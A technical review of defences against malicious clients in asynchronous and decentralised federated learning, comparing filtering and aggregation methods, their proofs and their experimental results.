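No honest gradient is longer than $M$, so the squared gradient is at most $M^2$ even without training, and the theorem is informative only if its error bound is smaller than that. Ignoring constants, this requires $q > 6$ with five attackers and $\theta = 1$. More repeated updates reduce the required $q$ by lowering $\theta$, but with 25 clients $\theta$ cannot fall below $(q-1)/(q+24)$, so $q$ must still be at least about 1.96. The constant in the published proof is 34, which raises these two thresholds to about 30 and 20. The experiments used $q = 1.1$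 and $q = 1.5$, where the theorem's bound is weaker than $M^2$. The bound also depends on the number of attackers, not their share, so larger federations with the same share of attackers need a larger $q$.

A single client can also stop training by never reporting. The round then never ends, the weights never reset, and each further update counts for less. With $q = 1.1$, a client's 51st update has a weight of 0.0085 and its 101st a weight of 0.00007. The published algorithm has no time limit on rounds. Adding one would exclude the slowest clients from some rounds, and they may be honest.

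Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues tested Throttle with a slow client, on a regression problem with 40 clients and no attackers. After computing each gradient, one client paused for 100 times as long as the computation had taken. This had little effect on progress per computed gradient, but the client still supplied 1.7% of the updates, compared with an equal share of 2.5%, so it was not a severe straggler. In the same setting without the slow client, Throttle's final error was at least 19 times smaller than with ordinary asynchronous training. The researchers attribute this to the shrinking weights, which allow larger steps.

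The test with attackers used handwritten digits and 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, although the paper's appendix gives a total of 20. In the flooding experiments, Byzantine clients sent between one third and 94% of the updates, and Throttle remained accurate throughout. It did better than BASGDm when attackers kept sending the same random vector, and under flooding it did better than Dahan and Levy's method with the geometric median. Dahan and Levy's assumptions exclude Byzantine shares above one half, so Throttle's advantage over their method is unsurprising at those shares.

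Throttle did badly against the Empire attack, the reversed average from *Fall of Empires*, here multiplied by six. It reached 59.6% and 61.5% with its two settings of $q$, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm and 94.0% for Dahan and Levy's method with the geometric median. All the methods reached about 99% without an attack. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues expect that momentum, which both rivals use, and a better clipping limit would narrow the gap. Clipping itself may be part of the problem, because it gives all long updates the same length, and noisy honest gradients partly cancel one another while the attackers' vectors all point the same way.

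In the Empire test, only a third of the updates were Byzantine. In the tests with a larger share, the attackers sent vectors unrelated to the gradient, so the experiments do not show what happens when attackers flood the server with reversed gradients.

All clients in these tests drew examples from the same full training set. The tests therefore did not cover clients with different data, where capping fast clients also changes how much each client's data influences the model. In the example with minima at 0 and 10, Throttle with $q = 2$ and no clipping would settle near 2.5. That is closer to the joint minimum of 5 than plain asynchronous training gets, but it still favours the fast client.

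### When only some clients take part

A server can avoid waiting for everyone by inviting only a few clients to each round, but attackers may then outnumber honest clients in a round even when a clear majority of all clients are honest. Suppose five of 25 clients are Byzantine and the server invites each client with a probability of one tenth. Attackers then have a 7.4% chance of outnumbering honest participants in any given round. In two thirds of these cases, no honest client takes part. Over ten rounds, the chance that attackers outnumber honest participants at least once is 54%.

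In such a round, a median can return whatever the attackers choose. Larger groups make such rounds much less likely. If a server invites 100 clients at random from a population with 20% attackers, the chance of a Byzantine majority is below one in a billion per round. This calculation does not hold in asynchronous training, because the fastest clients report first and attackers can always answer quickly.

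Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, deal with unlucky rounds by keeping a momentum vector for every client on the server. In each round, the server applies the robust rule to all $n$ vectors, including those of absent clients, so attackers remain a minority of the inputs. Their method, DeMoA, resembles Dahan and Levy's in this respect, but it gives all clients equal weight and still waits for those it has invited. If each client takes part with probability $p$ and $g_i$ is its new gradient, the update is

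$$m_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i + \alpha g_i & \text{if client } i \text{ takes part,}\\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, every stored vector shrinks by 5% per round, and a client that takes part adds half of its new gradient. After a client has been absent for ten rounds, about 60% of its old vector remains.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada argue that this form is less noisy than usual momentum, in which absent clients' vectors stay unchanged. But their comparison leaves out a term, and this form can be noisier. Suppose that every gradient is 1 and a client's stored value is already 1. Usual momentum keeps it at 1 whether or not the client takes part. DeMoA changes it to 1.45 if the client takes part and to 0.95 if it does not. The average is still 1, but honest clients with identical data now have different values, which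 makes attackers' values harder to tell from honest ones.

Differences of this kind may be why the proof tolerates so few attackers. When clients have the same data, $\alpha = 1$, and the robust rule has a constant of $c = 10$, the Byzantine share must be below

$$\frac{1}{600(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.1$, the limit is one attacker in 540 clients. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada call the condition mild because the limit does not go to zero as participation falls, but the condition rules out even one attacker among 25 clients. Where the proof applies, the lasting error from differences in clients' data does not grow when fewer clients take part.

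The experiments went far beyond this limit, with five attackers among 25 clients and participation rates of 50% and 10%. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, each with similar and with different data across clients, and five attacks, including mimic and the two from 2019. With centred clipping, DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings. On CIFAR-10 with 10% participation, methods that applied centred clipping only to the invited clients collapsed after most of those clients were Byzantine at some point in the first pass through the data. DeMoA did poorly with some other robust rules. Nobody has yet tested it against an attack designed to exploit the stored vectors.

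Like client momentum in general, the method suits a federation whose clients return regularly. At 10% participation, a client reports once every ten rounds on average, so its stored vector is still roughly up to date if the steps are small. The server also has to store a model-sized vector for each client, so a million phones would require a million times the model's storage.

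## Can a late honest update be told apart from a malicious one?

A server can limit each client's weight without deciding who is honest, but attackers can still send any update they like within that limit. Filters try to block harmful updates by judging their content. This is difficult because an honest update can be far from the current average if it was computed from an old model or unusual data, as with the small clinic in the first section.

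### Why distance is not enough

Suppose most clients have the loss $w^2/2$, so their gradient is $w$. The model has just moved from $w=4$ to $w=1$, so an up-to-date gradient from one of these clients is 1. One client has unusual data, with the loss $(w+2)^2/2$ and the gradient $w+2$. Late clients send gradients they computed at $w=4$.

| Sender | Gradient | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client, on time | 1 | 0 |
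| Ordinary client, late | 4 | 3 |
| Unusual client, on time | 3 | 2 |
| Unusual client, late | 6 | 5 |
| Attacker | −3 | 4 |

A server that rejects every update more than 3.5 away from 1 stops the attacker, but it also rejects the late client with unusual data. With a threshold of 5, it accepts all five updates. An attacker who knows the threshold is 3.5 can send −2.5, which passes and still pushes the model the wrong way. To keep out every gradient with the wrong sign, the server needs a threshold of 1 or less, which lets in only the ordinary client that was on time.

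More generally, if $L$ bounds the curvature of client $i$'s loss, its gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla \ell_i(w_{t-\tau}) - \nabla \ell_H(w_t)\| \le L\,\|w_{t-\tau}-w_t\| + \|\nabla \ell_i(w_t) - \nabla \ell_H(w_t)\|,$$

apart from batch noise. The first term on the right comes from staleness and the second from the client's data. A threshold generous enough for both gives attackers the same room. The Min-Max attack exploits this by keeping the malicious update no further from any other update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

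In *AsyncFilter*, Kang and Li (2024) plotted the updates of 500 clients training a digit recogniser. Updates with the same staleness clustered around a common centre, but more loosely when data was unevenly distributed across clients. Even when clients had similar data, updates from different model versions differed more from each other than poisoned updates differed from genuine ones.

### Comparing a client with its own past

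Kardam, which Damaskinos and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests how fast a client's gradients change. The server divides the change in the client's gradient by the change in the model between its two latest updates:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\|g_i - g_i^{\text{old}}\|}{\|w - w^{\text{old}}\|}.$$

It rejects the gradient if this ratio is high compared with other clients' ratios. In the example, both honest clients' gradients change by 3 when the model moves from 4 to 1, so both have a ratio of 1 and neither is rejected for having unusual data or an old model.

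However, the ratio does not depend on a gradient's direction. An attacker who reverses every gradient sends −4 and then −1, which also gives a ratio of 1, and one who always sends −3 has a ratio of zero. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) uses a similar test to check models from possibly malicious servers, and adds a second test because a crafted model can pass the first while being arbitrarily far from the correct ones. Honest clients can also fail the test because of noise. If the model has moved by only 0.1 and a new random batch changes the gradient by 1, the ratio is about 10.

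Kardam also has a frequency filter, which stops a few clients from supplying most of the gradients in a consecutive sequence. It gives old gradients less weight. A gradient that is $\tau$ versions late can be weighted by $1/(1+\tau)$, so one that is ten versions late counts for one eleventh as much as a fresh one. The server must recognise each client and keep its previous gradient, and fewer than a third of the clients can be Byzantine. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the frequency filter may be too harsh for asynchronous systems.

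In *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, Yang and Li counted Kardam's rejections on CIFAR-10. They divided the data at random among 30 clients and gave the clients random delays. Three clients sent their gradients multiplied by −10. Kardam rejected 51%, 57% or 89% of honest gradients when set to tolerate three, eight or 14 attackers, respectively. At each setting it rejected almost exactly the same share of malicious gradients, so its filtering was no better than random. At the highest setting, the frequency filter alone removed 85% of both honest and malicious gradients.

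Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, tested Kardam against the same attack and got a different result. Kardam rejected all the malicious gradients, but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. Their test was less fair, because four or eight of the ten clients were Byzantine, more than Kardam is meant to tolerate. They point out that the original Kardam paper reported the share of malicious gradients rejected but not the share of honest ones.

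### Comparing updates with trusted data

Zeno++ is Xie and colleagues' alternative. The server holds a small trusted dataset and computes its own gradient $v$ on it. It rescales each incoming gradient $g$ to the length of $v$ and accepts it if

$$\cos(g,v) \ge \frac{\rho}{\eta} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ are settings. (This is a rearranged form of the published rule.) FLTrust uses a similar comparison to weight updates in synchronous rounds. Zeno++ needs no other client's update, no limit on clients' delays and no honest majority, and clients can remain anonymous.

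In the example, trusted data from ordinary clients give $v=1$. The server shortens the honest gradients of 3, 4 and 6 to 1 and accepts them, and it can reject every negative gradient. But an honest client whose loss is smallest at 10 would send −9, and the server would reject it too.

With the published settings, the right-hand side is $0.02 - 0.1/\|v\|^2$. If $v$ has length 1, a gradient can point slightly away from $v$ and still pass. If $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, every gradient passes, including an exact reversal, although rescaling keeps the step small.

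Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and randomly divided data. The server held 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. Delays varied randomly from zero to a maximum, which they set as high as 15. When four clients sent their gradients multiplied by −10, training was only slightly slower than ordinary asynchronous training without attackers. With eight such clients, training was slower still but made progress and did much better than training on the server's images alone. Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients.

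The convergence proof does not guarantee that the error keeps shrinking in long runs. It bounds the squared gradient at order $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ after $T$ accepted updates, where $\alpha$ is a constant, but its conditions on $\rho$ and $\eta$ make $\rho/\eta$ at least $\alpha\sqrt{LT}$. In a long enough run this ratio exceeds 1, and no gradient could pass because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Making $\alpha$ shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$ would let gradients pass, but the bound would then stop shrinking with $T$.

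*AFLGuard* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also compares clients' updates with a trusted one. According to Kang and Li, it accepts a client's update only if its direction and size are both close to those of the server's update. The size test could reject the late ordinary client in the example, whose gradient of 4 is four times as long as the server's, whereas Zeno++ would shorten that gradient and use it.

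Both methods depend on where the trusted data come from. Xie and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, or a group of trusted clients who upload examples with added noise. Kang and Li object that collecting clients' data in advance undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to protect.

In *SecureAFL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the server 100 clean examples drawn at random from all clients' data, which a real server could not do. The image dataset CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so such a sample misses 37 of them on average. Without an attack, AFLGuard still had the same test error as undefended training, 43%, while Zeno++ had 48%. However, an average over all classes can hide large losses in a few, so these figures do not show that clients with the missing classes had a fair influence.

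Gao and colleagues tested both methods under attack on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and found that errors rose sharply as clients' data became more uneven. They attribute this to a mismatch between the trusted data and the clients' data. Since the trusted sample came from all clients' data, the mismatch is probably between the average client and individual clients, and collecting more examples of the same kind would not remove it.

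### Comparing updates from the same model version

A late update stands out less when compared with others that started from the same model. In the example, the late ordinary client's update of 4 matches what every other ordinary client computed at 4. The late unusual client's update now differs from theirs by 2 instead of 5.

Kang and Li's AsyncFilter groups updates by staleness and keeps a moving average for each group. The server scores each update by its distance from its group's average and divides the scores into three clusters. It rejects the cluster with the highest scores, uses the one with the lowest, and saves the middle one for a later step. The server needs no data of its own and no estimate of $f$. But one cluster always has the highest scores, so the server rejects some updates even if every client is honest.

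The main tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Most clients were fast and a few were very slow. The server updated the model whenever 40 client updates had arrived, and data was split unevenly among clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced accuracy to 26.3% without a defence, and AsyncFilter raised it to 53.2%. Against the same attack on Fashion-MNIST, AsyncFilter lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.1%. Without attackers, it lowered accuracy on CINIC-10 by 2.6 percentage points. Kang and Li also tested a variant with two clusters. They say it rejected too many honest updates from clients with uneven data, but they report only the resulting accuracy, not the share rejected.

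Cox, Mălan and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, propose Catalyst, which adapts the clustering in FLAME.

1. The server waits for $2f+1$ updates computed on its latest model.
2. It clusters them by angle as FLAME does, then clips and averages the largest cluster.
3. When a late update arrives, the server sends that client the latest model. Before the next step, it clusters the late update again with the earlier ones from the same model version. If the update passes, the server includes it with a weight that falls with its age.

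At least $f+1$ of the first $2f+1$ updates are honest, but they may not form one cluster. With $f=10$, if differences in data split the 11 honest updates into groups of six and five, ten identical malicious updates form the largest cluster. The server must know $f$ and store recent updates. In the experiments, it kept five model versions, so it discarded any update more than four versions late, regardless of its content.

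Catalyst's main test had 40 clients, ten of them malicious, and unevenly distributed image data. When attackers sent gradients multiplied by −10, Catalyst reached 68.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a fixed training time, compared with 39.3% for BASGD and 10.1% for Kardam. Catalyst reached only 64.6% without an attack, but in that case the server combined as few as two updates per step instead of 21, so the two results are not directly comparable. The test also included hardly any real stragglers, because computing times averaged 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, so few clients took even one and a half times as long as the average.

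Cox and colleagues also compared Catalyst with a version of FLAME that ignored late updates. Catalyst did better when $f$ was small relative to the number of clients. In that case the server waits for only a few updates, and a filter that ignores the rest loses many clients' data.

Catalyst's tolerance also depends on attackers sending updates. In another test, Cox and colleagues raised the number of attackers to 27 of 60 clients (45%), and accuracy held up. With that many attackers, the server would wait for 55 updates. If all 27 had stayed silent, only 33 updates could have arrived and training would have stopped. Tolerating $f$ silent attackers requires at least $3f+1$ clients.

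### Estimating what the missing clients would send

In SecureAFL, Gao and colleagues correct old gradients for the movement of the model. The server stores each client's recent updates and estimates what client $k$ would send now:

$$\hat g_k = g_k^{\text{old}} + H_k\,(w - w_k^{\text{old}}).$$

$H_k$ describes how the client's gradient changes as the model changes, and the server approximates it from recent differences. In the example, $H_k = 1$. The late ordinary client's old gradient becomes $4 + (1-4) = 1$, and the late unusual client's becomes 3. These are the gradients the clients would send if they were up to date.

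When an update arrives, the server computes the same ratio $\lambda_i$ as in Kardam and accepts the update if the ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all ratios so far. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted update and the estimates for the other $n-1$ clients. If it rejects the update, it uses only the estimates. Even when every client is honest and the ratios change little over time, the server rejects about one update in five. These rejections matter less than in Kardam, because the server keeps estimating that client's updates in later steps.

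Gao and colleagues used 50 clients, ten of them malicious. They drew each update's delay at random from zero to ten model versions and gave half of each class's examples to one group of clients. The table shows test errors on CIFAR-10, except in the last column, which shows the success rate of a backdoor that attackers planted by enlarging their updates. In the adaptive attack, the attackers have full knowledge of the defence.

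| Method | No attack | Sign flipping | Min-Max | Adaptive | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 48% | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Kardam | 25% | 33% | 82% | 87% | 42% |
| BASGD | 29% | 42% | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 34% | 32% | 54% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 39% | 37% | 26% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 29% | 32% | 35% | 3% |

SecureAFL clearly did best against the backdoor. Against the adaptive attack, Zeno++ did slightly better, helped by its clean examples. On Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL stayed accurate with delays of up to 50 versions.

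Gao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, again on Fashion-MNIST. Against the adaptive attack, the ratio test without estimates gave an error of 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Estimates and the median without the ratio test also gave 90%. Using the test and the estimates with a plain average instead of the median gave 35%, and the complete method gave 18%. Testing how fast gradients change therefore helps when combined with other defences but gives little protection alone.

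The estimates' error averaged 81% of the true update's length early in training and 59% near the end. An error of 59% can put an estimate up to 36 degrees off the true update's direction. The convergence proof assumes that the estimation error and the delays are bounded and that fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. Its error bound includes a lasting error from uneven data, noise and poor estimates, plus a term that grows with the square of the longest delay. Raising the delay limit from 10 versions to 50 makes that term 25 times larger unless the server takes smaller steps.

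The server must also store several model-sized vectors per client. For a model with a billion parameters, storing three differences for each of 50 clients would take about 600 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this history also weakens privacy, because it lets the server infer more about each client.

### Comparing what the models compute

Parameters are an indirect guide to a model's behaviour. Swapping two units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes many parameters but none of the outputs. In *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore compare features, the intermediate values that a network computes from an input. In their method, Belisa, the server uses a reference model trained on public data to measure how clients' features differ. It then clusters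 these differences, called fingerprints, and filters out the models it classifies as malicious.

Shen and colleagues report that Belisa's average test error across six datasets and five attacks was 0.42 times that of other methods. That could still be a large error. If the other methods averaged 80%, Belisa would average about 34%.

The public data need not come from clients, which avoids the main privacy objection to Zeno++ and AFLGuard, but they must be relevant to the clients' task. If a hospital's rare cases have no public counterpart, the reference model may give the server little basis for judging that hospital's features. A backdoor could also go undetected if the model's features are normal on every input without the trigger.

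### Can an attacker pretend to be slow?

Any client can receive a model and wait before replying. The server can record which version it sent, but it cannot tell whether the client spent the time computing. Cox and colleagues assume that attackers know when every client will report and can send their own updates just before or after.

Attackers gain more by delaying their updates against some filters than others. Kardam and SecureAFL limit the ratio of the change in a client's gradient to the change in the model since that client's last update, so a client that reports rarely can change its gradient more. With a limit of 1, an attacker who waits until the model has moved by 30 instead of 3 can change its gradient by 30 instead of 3. With AsyncFilter, attackers can wait until they fall into a staleness group with few honest members, where their own updates make up most of the average. Catalyst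 is less vulnerable to waiting because it compares a late update with at least $2f+1$ others from the same version and accepts only one per client. Zeno++ does not use a gradient's age, so waiting does not help the attacker.

Attackers can also send a correct gradient for an old model. As in the mimic attack, testing the content of the update cannot distinguish it from an honest client's. Reducing the weight of all old updates limits the harm but equally reduces the influence of slow honest clients.

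The experiments described here assigned delays at random, so they do not show how well the filters would work against attackers who choose their timing. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues develop attacks on defences for semi-asynchronous training, where the server still waits for a batch of updates, some of them late.

### What rejection costs a slow client

The measured rejection rates come from Kardam and Zeno++, in tests that divided the data at random. They are averages over all honest gradients, so they do not show whether late ones were rejected more often. No rate is available for late clients with unusual data, the group for which the trade-off matters most.

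The same rejection rate also hurts a slow client more than a fast one. If the server rejects half of all honest gradients at random, a client that sends thousands still has a large influence, but a client that sends only five has a 3% chance of losing them all. At 89%, the highest rate measured for Kardam in Yang and Li's test, that chance is 56%. Rejections are unlikely to be random for a clinic with unusual patients. Its data change little between updates, so whatever caused the first rejection will probably cause the others.

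## How do clients protect themselves when there is no server?

The filters described so far run on a server that receives updates from every client and sends them all the same model. Without a server, each node receives messages only from its neighbours and must decide alone which to use. An attacker can send different messages to different neighbours, so honest nodes may drift apart even if each carefully filters what it receives.

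The number of attackers is also a worse predictor of harm than it is with a server. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) points out that the harm depends on how much weight honest nodes give to attackers' messages. One attacker connected to every node can do more damage than many attackers with a few unimportant links.

### One attacker between two groups

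Suppose six honest nodes form two groups of three. All nodes within a group are linked, and a single link joins node A1 in the first group to node B1 in the second. The first group's nodes hold the value 0 and the second group's hold 10, so the honest average is 5. In each round of gossip, node $i$ moves towards its neighbours:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the link to node $j$. Without attackers, the link between A1 and B1 gradually brings all six nodes to 5.

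Now suppose an attacker links to both A1 and B1, with the same weight as the link between them. The attacker reports a value of −10 to A1 and 20 to B1. B1 pulls A1 up as much as the attacker pulls it down, so A1 stays at 0, and B1 stays at 10 for the same reason. The groups never agree, although six of the seven nodes are honest. A1 and B1 could compare the attacker's messages, but without digital signatures neither could verify what the other claims to have received.

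He and colleagues call this kind of attack dissensus. They also prove that in some networks no rule can guarantee the correct average. In their example, every node in group A holds 0, and the group has two outside links, one to a real group of the same size and one to an attacker that simulates a whole group. The honest average is 0 if the real group holds 0 and the fake one holds 1, but 0.5 if those values are swapped. Group A cannot tell these cases apart, so its answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. With 100 nodes in each real group, the attacker is one node in 201 and controls two of 9,903 links.

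### Trimming among neighbours

*BRIDGE* (2019) applies the trimmed mean to each node's neighbourhood. For every parameter $k$, node $i$ drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values it receives, averages the rest with its own, and takes a gradient step:

$$[w_i]_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{|C_{i,k}|}\sum_{j \in C_{i,k}} [w_j]_k - \eta\,[\nabla \ell_i(w_i)]_k .$$

The set $C_{i,k}$ contains node $i$ and the neighbours whose values it kept, and $b$ is the largest number of attackers the system should tolerate. The nodes must run synchronously, exchanging models in every round. Under its assumptions, *BRIDGE* proves that all honest nodes reach the same model and that this model approaches the best one as the data grows.

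In the graph with two groups, trimming fails even without an attacker. A1 receives two zeros from its own group and 10 from B1. With $b=1$, it drops the 10 and one zero, so it stays at 0. The proof therefore requires a denser graph. According to the overview *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), this condition ensures that $b$ attackers cannot isolate any subset of honest nodes during trimming.

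A standard measure of this kind of density is $r$-robustness. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses it for networks of language models that check one another's answers. A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least $r$ neighbours outside its group. Removing up to $k$ incoming links from every node lowers $r$ by at most $k$. Trimming ignores up to $2b$ links per node, so a $(2b+1)$-robust graph remains at least 1-robust, which means at least one node's information can still reach all the others.

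A complete graph of ten nodes, in which every node is linked to every other, is 5-robust and so meets this condition for $b=2$. A ring does not meet it even for $b=1$. It is only 1-robust, because the nodes at the ends of an arc have just one neighbour outside the arc. Trimming with $b=1$ on a ring discards both of a node's neighbours, so every node trains alone.

Trimming also does badly when the network's structure matches differences in the data, as it might when a single connection joins hospitals in two countries. He and colleagues tested this without attackers, using two tightly linked groups of nodes joined by a single link. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean or the geometric median, models in the first group reached only 50% accuracy, about what a model scores if it knows five of the ten digits. Nodes at the link received many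 models from their own group and only one from the other, which they treated as an outlier. Adding a second link between the groups did not help by itself, but combining it with bucketing raised all the rules above 50%.

Accuracy within a group can hide this failure. On CIFAR-10 with similar data across clients, models averaged within each group exceeded 80% accuracy under the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Averaging the models across both groups gave less than 30% accuracy, because the groups had settled on incompatible models.

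### Clipping differences from one's own model

ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues propose, keeps every neighbour's message but limits its pull:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i).$$

ClippedGossip is centred clipping with the node's own model as the starting guess and $\tau_i$ as the radius. With $\tau_i = 4$, a link weight of 1/4 and no attacker, A1 moves from 0 to 1 in the first round, while trimming leaves it at 0. In the test with separate digits, ClippedGossip matched plain averaging. But clipping does not stop the attacker in the first example, because it shortens the pulls of +10 and −10 equally and they still cancel.

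The guarantee depends on two numbers. The spectral gap $\gamma$ measures how well the honest nodes are connected: one round of plain averaging among them reduces their distance from the average by at least a factor of $1-\gamma$. It is 1 for a complete graph and 0 if the honest nodes are split into separate parts. The other number, $\delta_{\max}$, is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours. A round of ClippedGossip is certain to bring honest nodes closer to their average only if

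$$\gamma > c\,\sqrt{\delta_{\max}}$$

for some constant $c$. In the test with separate digits, $\gamma$ was 0.0154. Even with $c=1$, attackers could then have no more than about 0.024% of any node's weight. The second link raised $\gamma$ to 0.0286 and this limit to about 0.08%.

When training converges, the remaining squared gradient is of order $\delta_{\max}G^2/\gamma^2$, where $G^2$ bounds the spread of honest gradients. For the same attacker weight, this bound is about 4,200 times as large at $\gamma = 0.0154$ as for a complete graph. He et al. say that training is provably safe with $\gamma = 0.35$ and 10% attackers. That requires $c$ to be below about 1.1, but the later *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) describes the constant in the corresponding condition as large.

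The proof also uses a clipping radius that nodes cannot compute without knowing which neighbours are honest. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead set the radius from the distances to a node's closest neighbours, a practical rule that the theory does not cover. They tested ClippedGossip with uneven data on two sparse networks, one with ten honest nodes and one with nine, each with two attackers. It did best under all the attacks, and the geometric median came second. Both the theory and the tests require nodes to work in step.

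### Using one's own model as the reference

Each node can also compare its neighbours' models with its own and reject those that are too different. BALANCE, from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), accepts neighbour $j$'s model if

$$\|w_i - w_j\| \le c\,e^{-\kappa\lambda(t)}\,\|w_i\|,$$

where $c$ and $\kappa$ are settings and $\lambda(t)$ grows with the round number $t$. The node then combines its own model with the average of the accepted set $S_i$:

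$$w_i \leftarrow \alpha w_i + (1-\alpha)\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i} w_j .$$

If a node's model has length 10 and $c = 0.3$, the node at first accepts neighbours' models within a distance of 3. Once $\kappa\lambda(t)$ reaches 1, the limit is 1.1. The limit shrinks because honest models should become more alike as training proceeds. Each node needs only one distance calculation per neighbour, but all nodes have to follow the same rounds.

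The honest nodes must form a connected network, since no method can pass information between disconnected groups. Connection alone is not enough if their data differ. Suppose two honest groups train on different digits and their models drift further apart than the limit allows. Each group then rejects the other's models and is unlikely to accept them later, because the limit keeps falling. An attacker can also keep its model just within the limit, where it counts as much as any other accepted neighbour's.

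MoNNA, from *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022), drops distant models without a fixed threshold. It works in two phases.

1. Each node updates its momentum, as in client momentum, and takes a step along it.
2. The nodes exchange models. Each node collects $n-f-1$ models from others and, counting its own, averages the $n-2f$ that are closest to its own. It may repeat this phase several times before computing another gradient.

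A node does not wait for all $n-1$ others, so silent attackers cannot block it. But nodes must still follow the same numbered rounds, and MoNNA assumes that every pair of nodes can exchange models.

An attacker can exploit the use of separate references. Suppose four honest nodes hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a fifth, Byzantine node sends 0.8 to the node holding 0.9 and 1.3 to the node holding 1.2. Each honest node averages its own value with those of its nearest honest neighbours and any value the attacker sends it. The node at 0.9 then averages 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the node at 1.2 averages 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and none of the four honest values changes. One attacker among five nodes can therefore keep the honest nodes from ever agreeing, even in a complete graph.

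### How many attackers can a graph tolerate?

Gaucher and colleagues put these methods into one framework. Each node applies a robust rule $F$ to the differences between its own model and its neighbours':

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\,F\bigl(x_i - x_j : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\bigr).$$

In plain gossip, $F$ is the weighted sum of the differences between a node's model and its neighbours' models. ClippedGossip clips each difference before summing. Dropping the largest differences instead gives MoNNA's averaging rule when the graph is complete. Applying a robust rule directly to the neighbours' models works less well in a sparse graph, because a node's neighbours may not represent the whole network.

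The limit depends on the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ of the honest part of the graph. If all links have weight 1, this is the smallest possible value of

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{links}}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

over all ways of giving the honest nodes values that are not all equal. It is small when the nodes can be divided into two large groups with few links between them. For the two groups of three, it is about 0.44. For a complete graph of $h$ honest nodes, it is exactly $h$.

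Let $b$ be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee progress on every graph with a given $\mu_2$ unless

$$2b < \mu_2 .$$

This holds no matter how many honest neighbours each node has. In the two groups of three, A1 has one Byzantine neighbour, so $\mu_2$ would have to exceed 2. An algorithm may still succeed on particular graphs beyond the limit.

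In a complete graph, the condition becomes $2f < h$, so fewer than one third of all nodes may be Byzantine. With a server, the limit is one half if the honest updates are similar enough and the server uses a suitable aggregation rule. In a ring of ten nodes with one attacker, the nine honest nodes form a chain with $\mu_2 \approx 0.12$, so the ring does not meet the condition. Two attackers that are not next to each other split the honest nodes into two chains, so no method can train on all the honest nodes' data.

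Gaucher and colleagues' own rule, CS₊, clips differences to the length of the $2b$-th longest. If a node tolerates one attacker ($b = 1$) and its neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, it shortens the difference of 50 to 4. The node needs to know only $b$, not which neighbours are honest. CS₊ is guaranteed to work if $4b < \mu_2$, while their guarantee for MoNNA's averaging rule requires $8b < \mu_2$. The table shows how many attackers each condition allows.

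| Condition | Complete graph, 10 nodes | Complete graph, 100 nodes | Ring, 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method, $2b<\mu_2$ | 3 | 33 | 0 |
| CS₊, $4b<\mu_2$ | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| MoNNA's averaging rule, $8b<\mu_2$ | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Trimming, $(2b+1)$-robust graph | 2 | 24 | 0 |

The condition for trimming ensures that honest nodes agree, but not necessarily on something close to their original average. The other conditions ensure that one round brings honest nodes closer to that average overall.

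More rounds of averaging can increase the error, because attackers shift the average a little each time. With CS₊ on a complete graph of 100 nodes, the honest nodes eventually agree on a value. With two attackers, the squared distance between that value and the original average is at most 0.39 times the nodes' original variance. With 11 attackers, the bound is 7.7 times the variance, so the nodes could end up further from the average than they started.

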